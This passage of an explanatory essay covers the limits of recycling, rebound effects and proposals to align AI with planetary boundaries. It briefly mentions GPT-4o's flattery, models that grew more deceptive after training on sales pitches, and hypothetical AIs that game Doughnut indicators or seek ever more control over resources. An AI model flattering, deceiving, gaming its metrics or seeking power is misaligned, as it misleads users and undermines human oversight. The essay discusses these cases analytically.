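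Much of the rest is unavailable for recycling. Willi Haas and colleagues calculated in 2015 that people use about 44% of processed materials for energy, as fuel, food or animal feed, and burned fuel can't be recycled. Other materials go into buildings and roads that will stay in use for decades. Circle Economy estimates that recycling everything possible, without consuming less, would raise the share only to about 25%.

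Growth limits the share even for metals, which recyclers can melt down again and again. If a product lasts L years, demand grows at a rate g, and recyclers recover a fraction c of what people discard, then

recycled share = c / (1 + g)^L.

Suppose copper stays in cables for 30 years and recyclers recover 80% of it. If demand stayed constant, recycled copper could meet 80% of demand. If demand grew 3% a year, recycled copper could meet only 33%, because the cables discarded today date from when demand was 41% of its present level. Recovering all the copper would raise that share to 41%.

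Recovery is never perfect. If 80% of copper is recovered each cycle, about half of the original amount remains in use after three cycles. Tyres and brake pads wear away as dust too thinly spread to collect. Separating mixed materials takes energy, paper fibres shorten each time a mill pulps them, and traces of copper in scrap steel make it unsuitable for some uses.

### Whether recycling replaces mining

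A tonne of recycled metal reduces mining only if somebody mines a tonne less because of it. Suppose that when the price of a metal falls by $1, mines produce 3 tonnes less and customers buy 2 tonnes more. If recyclers put an extra 5 tonnes on the market, the price has to fall by $1 for everything to sell. Mining drops by 3 tonnes and total use rises by 2, so the recycled metal displaces only 60% of its own weight. In general,

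displacement = s / (s + d),

where s is how much mines cut output for each dollar the price falls, and d is how much more customers buy. The formula assumes that recycled and new metal are interchangeable. Poor-quality recycled plastic that ends up in park benches may displace wood, or nothing, and leave the production of new plastic unchanged.

Trevor Zink and Roland Geyer named this problem "circular economy rebound" in 2017, by analogy with the extra driving that follows a gain in fuel efficiency. With Richard Startz, they then studied the US aluminium market and concluded that recycled metal was unlikely to displace new metal one for one. In 2018, Tamar Makov and David Font Vivanco estimated that rebound could cancel about a third of the emissions savings from reusing smartphones, and possibly all of them, partly because people who buy a cheaper second-hand phone spend the money they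 save on other things.

These studies depend on estimates of how buyers and producers respond to prices, which are uncertain and vary between markets. Recycling can still be worthwhile even if it displaces only some production from raw materials. Making aluminium from scrap, for example, takes around a twentieth of the energy needed to make it from ore.

A recycling rate is a poor target by itself. A town that uses 100 tonnes of packaging and recycles 50 has a rate of 50%. If it later uses 200 tonnes and recycles 120, the rate rises to 60%, but the amount it burns or buries also rises, from 50 tonnes to 80. A government that wants less mining and less waste could measure both directly, and tighten a cap or raise a tax on new materials whenever either exceeds the target set for it.

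## Proposals to align AI with Earth-system limits

AI's total energy use has risen even though each task needs less energy. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. But people use AI more and give it harder tasks, and data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

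AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system do what people intend. Three recent proposals extend the idea to the environment: the Earth alignment principle, planet-centred AI, and a reform of the economy in which companies develop AI. All three focus more on how AI changes what people produce and consume than on the electricity it uses.

### AI's direct footprint

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. Earlier in 2026, the IEA projected that they would use 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity. The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, raises the projection to about 1,000 TWh. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the agency also expects data centres' carbon dioxide emissions to rise by 70% by 2030. If electricity use doubles while emissions rise by 70%, emissions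 per unit of electricity fall by about 15%, which is relative rather than absolute decoupling.

Data centres' sources of electricity differ greatly between regions. The agency expects gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for large American data centres in 2030, and coal to supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China. Renewables should meet about 70% of data centres' electricity needs in the European Union.

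Data centres also run email, banking and video, so AI accounts for only part of these totals, but its share is growing. Electricity use in centres built mainly for AI rose by 50% in 2025. An AI agent, which carries out a series of steps on its own, can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as generating a simple text answer. Even so, the IEA projects that in 2035 all data centres will cause only about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions, or 350 million tonnes.

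Water is more of a local problem. Pharand-Deschênes's *Earth Is the Training Distribution* cites an estimate that AI servers in the United States could need 731 to 1,125 million cubic metres of water a year by 2030. That is less than 0.05% of the 2,600 cubic kilometres that people consume worldwide. But two-thirds of the data centres built since 2022 are in regions already short of water. A global total doesn't show these local shortages, and neither did the freshwater boundary when it was a single worldwide volume.

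### Effects through the wider economy

AI can reduce energy use by forecasting the output of wind farms, spotting faults in power grids or adjusting industrial processes. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses like these could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035. That is nearly four times the electricity that data centres are likely to use in 2030. But AI may also make the economy grow faster, which would raise energy demand.

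| Effect | Estimated size | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by data centres | 950–1,000 TWh (about 3.5 exajoules) | 2030 |
| Extra energy demand from AI-driven growth | 1–4% of world energy demand | 2035 |
| Energy that known uses of AI could save | Over 13 exajoules (3% of world final energy consumption) | 2035 |

The possible saving is about as large as the extra demand from growth, so these estimates do not show whether AI will raise or lower energy use overall. The saving depends on energy companies and factories adopting the tools. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that adoption is slow because companies lack digital skills, keep their data in incompatible systems and worry about cyberattacks.

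The IEA concludes that energy policy and energy technology will affect demand much more than AI-driven economic growth will. That is good evidence against treating AI as the main influence on future energy use, as long as AI's effect on growth is moderate. The agency's model adds up productivity gains task by task, and some AI researchers expect far faster growth than it projects. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, a country would have to cut emissions per unit of GDP by about 28% a year to halve its emissions in ten years, compared with 9.4% a year at 3% growth.

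Research on AI's environmental benefits has often left out these wider effects. O'Neill and colleagues report that over 80% of studies portray AI's effect on the environment as positive, but that most of them examine how AI could help with one specific problem.

Testing only a self-driving car can overstate how much it reduces emissions, because the test misses the extra driving that easier travel encourages. *Position* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) cites a study in which automation cut a car's emissions from driving by an average of 21%. Estimates of the extra driving range from 2% to 47%. With 2% more driving, total emissions from driving would fall by 19% (0.79 × 1.02 ≈ 0.81), but with 47% more, they would rise by 16%. The saving would disappear at about 27% more driving.

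### The Earth alignment principle

Gaffney, Luers and colleagues (2025), in *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, propose that people develop and use AI in ways that promote a stable planet for the benefit of humankind. They set three criteria:

- AI should speed up the shift to production and consumption within planetary boundaries, or at least not obstruct it.
- People everywhere should have fair access to AI tools for sustainability, and AI should not concentrate power.
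- AI should support social cohesion and trust, and give people reliable information.

Gaffney and colleagues include the last two criteria because protecting the planet requires collective decisions, and societies with more trust are better at agreeing to protect shared resources. A system can fall anywhere between strong alignment and strong misalignment. Strong alignment requires meeting all three criteria throughout the system's life.

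One comment proposes that governments class AI systems as "high risk" or "unacceptable risk" if they could foreseeably threaten the stability of the Earth system. Companies would have to report their environmental impact, including the effects of their business models. A developer that relies on advertising, for example, would have to consider whether its income depends on people buying more. One of the comment's lead writers works for Microsoft and another contributor has received funding from Google DeepMind, so the proposals come partly from people with ties to the AI industry.

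The principle states aims but lacks the measurements needed to judge a particular system. Suppose route-planning software cuts a delivery company's fuel use per parcel by 10%, and cheaper delivery leads customers to order 20% more parcels. Total fuel use rises by 8%. Whether the software fails the first criterion depends on how many of the extra orders it caused, which its developer cannot easily measure. The criteria also provide no way to compare a system that cuts emissions but concentrates power with one that does neither.

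*Environmental alignment for artificial intelligence* (2025) introduces a narrower version of the idea, covering what AI systems do and recommend but not the energy they use. For example, a travel assistant might use very little electricity and still steer millions of people towards flights when a train would do.

### Planet-centred AI

Pérez-Ortiz, who also worked on the multi-agent climate simulations described earlier, argues that developers should treat ecological limits as design constraints. She bases this on a distinction between tame and wicked problems. Turning the turbines in a wind farm to produce the most electricity is a tame problem, because the goal is clear and engineers can measure success. Conservation is often a wicked problem, because people disagree about the goal and each intervention changes how they behave.

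For wicked problems, she wants developers to map the surrounding system before building anything, and to write down how the program's output is supposed to lead to a better result. She also wants them to compare the program with simpler methods and with using no AI, to monitor its wider effects after release, and to be ready to withdraw it.

One of her examples is a drone that reduces pesticide use. It may succeed in every field where a farmer tries it. But if only large farms can afford it, they may take over smaller ones and plant more of the single-crop fields that depend on pesticides.

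Pérez-Ortiz regards AI safety research as essential but aimed at a different risk from planet-centred AI. Safety researchers mainly ask whether a system pursues its intended goals and stays under control. Planet-centred AI concerns the effects of many people using a system that works as intended. For example, self-driving cars can follow every instruction and still add to traffic.

She also argues that in wicked domains, AI systems optimised for efficiency or narrow goals, with no explicit attention to feedback and long-term effects, are more likely to worsen instability than to reduce it. She says evidence could refute this claim, and proposes testing whether planet-centred systems reduce rebound or make it easier to stay within safe limits, compared with conventional systems.

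That test does not quite match the claim. Suppose conventional traffic software cut a city's emissions by 5% and a planet-centred version cut them by 8%. The planet-centred design would pass the test, but the conventional software would also have helped, which contradicts the claim. Testing the claim itself would require a representative sample of conventional systems and an agreed measure of instability, and neither exists yet.

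### The economic alignment problem

O'Neill and colleagues argue that developers can hardly align AI with human well-being and sustainability while the economy around them pursues other goals. They call this the economic alignment problem. Besides satisficing and resource caps, they propose turning AI companies into collectively owned non-profits, or moving development to an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. They also favour AI tools that help people with specific problems over agents that make decisions for them.

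An earlier paper reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines that engineers have solved the technical problem of alignment, but that governments barely restrain markets. Companies grow mainly by reinvesting the earnings they keep, which are

output − wages − payments to investors − depreciation − taxes.

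Suppose two companies start at the same size. One pays out much of its profit and grows by 5% a year, while the other reinvests everything and grows by 10%. After 30 years the second makes up 80% of their combined size, even if nobody in either company values growth for its own sake. In Pueyo's scenario, this selection for faster growth eventually drives wages to a minimum and payments to owners to zero. AI replaces the managers, and companies trade mostly with one another. They become extremely efficient but use every saving to expand, so the rebound effect is extreme too.

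The scenario is deliberately extreme. Shareholders can vote to receive dividends, and governments can tax companies or break them up. Pueyo doubts that such measures would last under global competition, but concedes that faster growth by each company might not produce faster growth overall.

### Does a growth economy train AI to pursue growth?

Developers train a language model to predict text, then reward it for answers that people prefer or that pass automatic checks. GDP is not among these rewards, so O'Neill and colleagues misdescribe training when they write that developing highly capable AI in an economy that seeks endless growth would train the AI to pursue exponential growth.

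A company competing for users has a reason to reward its models for whatever users like. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings, for example, contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. Competition can also shorten testing. Customers, meanwhile, use AI for their own purposes, so an oil company can use a perfectly obedient model to find more oil.

The claim is more plausible for agents that developers train directly on commercial results. The models in *Moloch's Bargain* became more deceptive after training on successful sales pitches. An agent rewarded for a shop's profits might learn to pursue sales at the expense of other things. It would still have learned that goal from a particular reward, rather than from the economy as a whole.

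These differences affect which remedy would work. A better reward could reduce flattery, but it would not stop the oil company, because its model already does what the user wants. Turning AI developers into non-profits would not stop it either, since a non-profit's model can also find oil. A carbon tax or a limit on drilling would act on the oil company directly. Public ownership does not guarantee better targets, since the Soviet nail factory was publicly owned and still had a bad one.

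### Would a Doughnut target be safer than GDP?

O'Neill and colleagues find it harder to imagine a catastrophe resulting from an AI asked to bring humanity into the Doughnut than from one asked to maximise GDP. The Doughnut's advantage is that it includes many things GDP omits and sets a level at which each is good enough, whereas an AI maximising GDP would always count more output as an improvement.

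The Doughnut is also a set of indicators, and an AI could improve them by unacceptable means. Suppose 35 of a country's 100 people live below the social minimum. If the government expels ten of them, the measured shortfall drops from 35% to 28%, because 25 of the remaining 90 are below the minimum. The country's resource use falls as well. The indicators for both rings of the Doughnut improve, although nobody is better off. This would plainly violate Raworth's stated aim of meeting everyone's needs, but the percentages don't capture that aim.

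Fanning and Raworth acknowledge that the world may be unable to enter the Doughnut by 2050. While it remains outside, an AI with this target would still be optimising, because it would have to minimise the remaining shortfalls and overshoots. Someone would have to decide how much each one counts, with all the problems of choosing weights.

A powerful AI may not stop even when it reaches its target. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who devised the thought experiment of an AI that turns the world into paperclips, pointed out that an AI told to make a fixed number of paperclips might keep using resources to become more certain that it had succeeded. An AI told to keep humanity within the Doughnut could likewise seek ever more control to rule out a future breach.

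The Doughnut is therefore a better guide than GDP for people comparing policies, but it is not a safe goal for a powerful system acting alone. O'Neill and colleagues prefer AI tools to agents, which addresses part of this problem. They imagine AI offering policy options for citizens to debate and vote on, so people could reject a plan that met its targets by expelling the poor.

### Growth as part of the solution

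Critics of post-growth economics argue that societies will solve environmental problems through growth and AI. They say that new ideas can raise the value of what people produce without using more materials, and that when an economy stops growing, one group can gain only at another's expense. In *A response to Daniel Susskind*, Parrique, who supports degrowth, addresses similar challenges, including whether degrowth would simply be a recession and whether it is politically possible.

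O'Neill and colleagues reply that the technology to stop climate change already exists and that the obstacles are political. This is largely true of electricity, where renewables are often the cheapest option, but less true of cement, aviation and farming. Technical and political obstacles are also connected, because solar power became easier to support politically once decades of innovation and subsidy had made it cheap.

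Limiting AI and limiting growth are separate decisions. A contributor to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Pausing AI vs degrowth in rich countries* similarly argues that someone can consistently support one and reject the other. A government could cap data centres' electricity use while still hoping for higher GDP.

### Who would bear the cost of a cap

Pharand-Deschênes proposes hard limits on AI's total use of resources, based on the remaining carbon budget, freshwater and other planetary boundaries. Countries and industries would each receive a budget for training and running AI.

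A cap would make computing more expensive everywhere. If companies could bid freely for what remained, an advertiser in a rich country might outbid a hospital in a poor one that uses AI to read X-rays. The cap would then advance the first criterion of Earth alignment but undermine the second, fair access. Reserving part of the budget for poorer countries would help, but rich countries would have to agree to it.

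National caps can also move the damage elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with strict limits on capacity. Many developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, instead. Eco-Business reports that residents there protested against the industry's water use in February 2026.

An international cap would avoid this, but governments see AI as a source of economic and military power, and each would fear that its rivals were cheating. Monitoring would be easier because only a handful of companies make the most advanced AI chips. A handful of companies also made CFCs, but no government depended on CFCs for its security.

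### Control before goals

Many AI safety researchers would first try to gain reliable control over what a system pursues. Without that control, it makes little difference whether developers ask for GDP growth or the Doughnut. Even the small models in *BioBlue* often drifted from their targets, although they received clear targets and regular feedback.

This is a strong argument against giving a highly capable agent responsibility for the planet, but a weaker one against reporting rules, carbon taxes or caps, which apply to companies and work whatever goals a model has. Delay is also harmful, because a gas power station built for a data centre now may run for decades.

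Some recommendations serve both purposes. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed a "scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. O'Neill and colleagues support the idea because it would leave decisions to people. Pharand-Deschênes adds that such systems would fit more easily within a fixed resource budget, since their design gives them no reason to expand their own infrastructure.

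### What companies and governments have adopted

The Exponential Roadmap Initiative, which works with companies to cut emissions, promotes the Earth alignment principle. Gaffney co-founded the organisation, so its support is not independent. No government has made the principle binding, used planetary boundaries to cap AI's total energy use or required an AI system to pursue the Doughnut. In the counts Pérez-Ortiz cites, only 16–26% of AI ethics guidelines explicitly address the environment or non-human life.

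Governments have gone further on reporting. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of most general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption for regulators. A separate EU rule requires larger data centres to report their energy and water use. In the United States, a 2023 executive order on AI included environmental considerations, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025.

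Pharand-Deschênes writes that no major technology company reports its AI-specific emissions. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, but it did not publish the number of requests, so outsiders could not work out the total.

An international standard for software emissions, ISO/IEC 21031, has a similar limitation. It calculates

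(E × I + M) per R,

where E is the energy the software uses, I is the carbon emitted per unit of energy, M is the emissions from making the hardware, and R is a unit of use, such as one request. A developer can use this score to find wasteful code. But a company that halves its emissions per request while answering three times as many requests improves its score and raises its total emissions by 50%.
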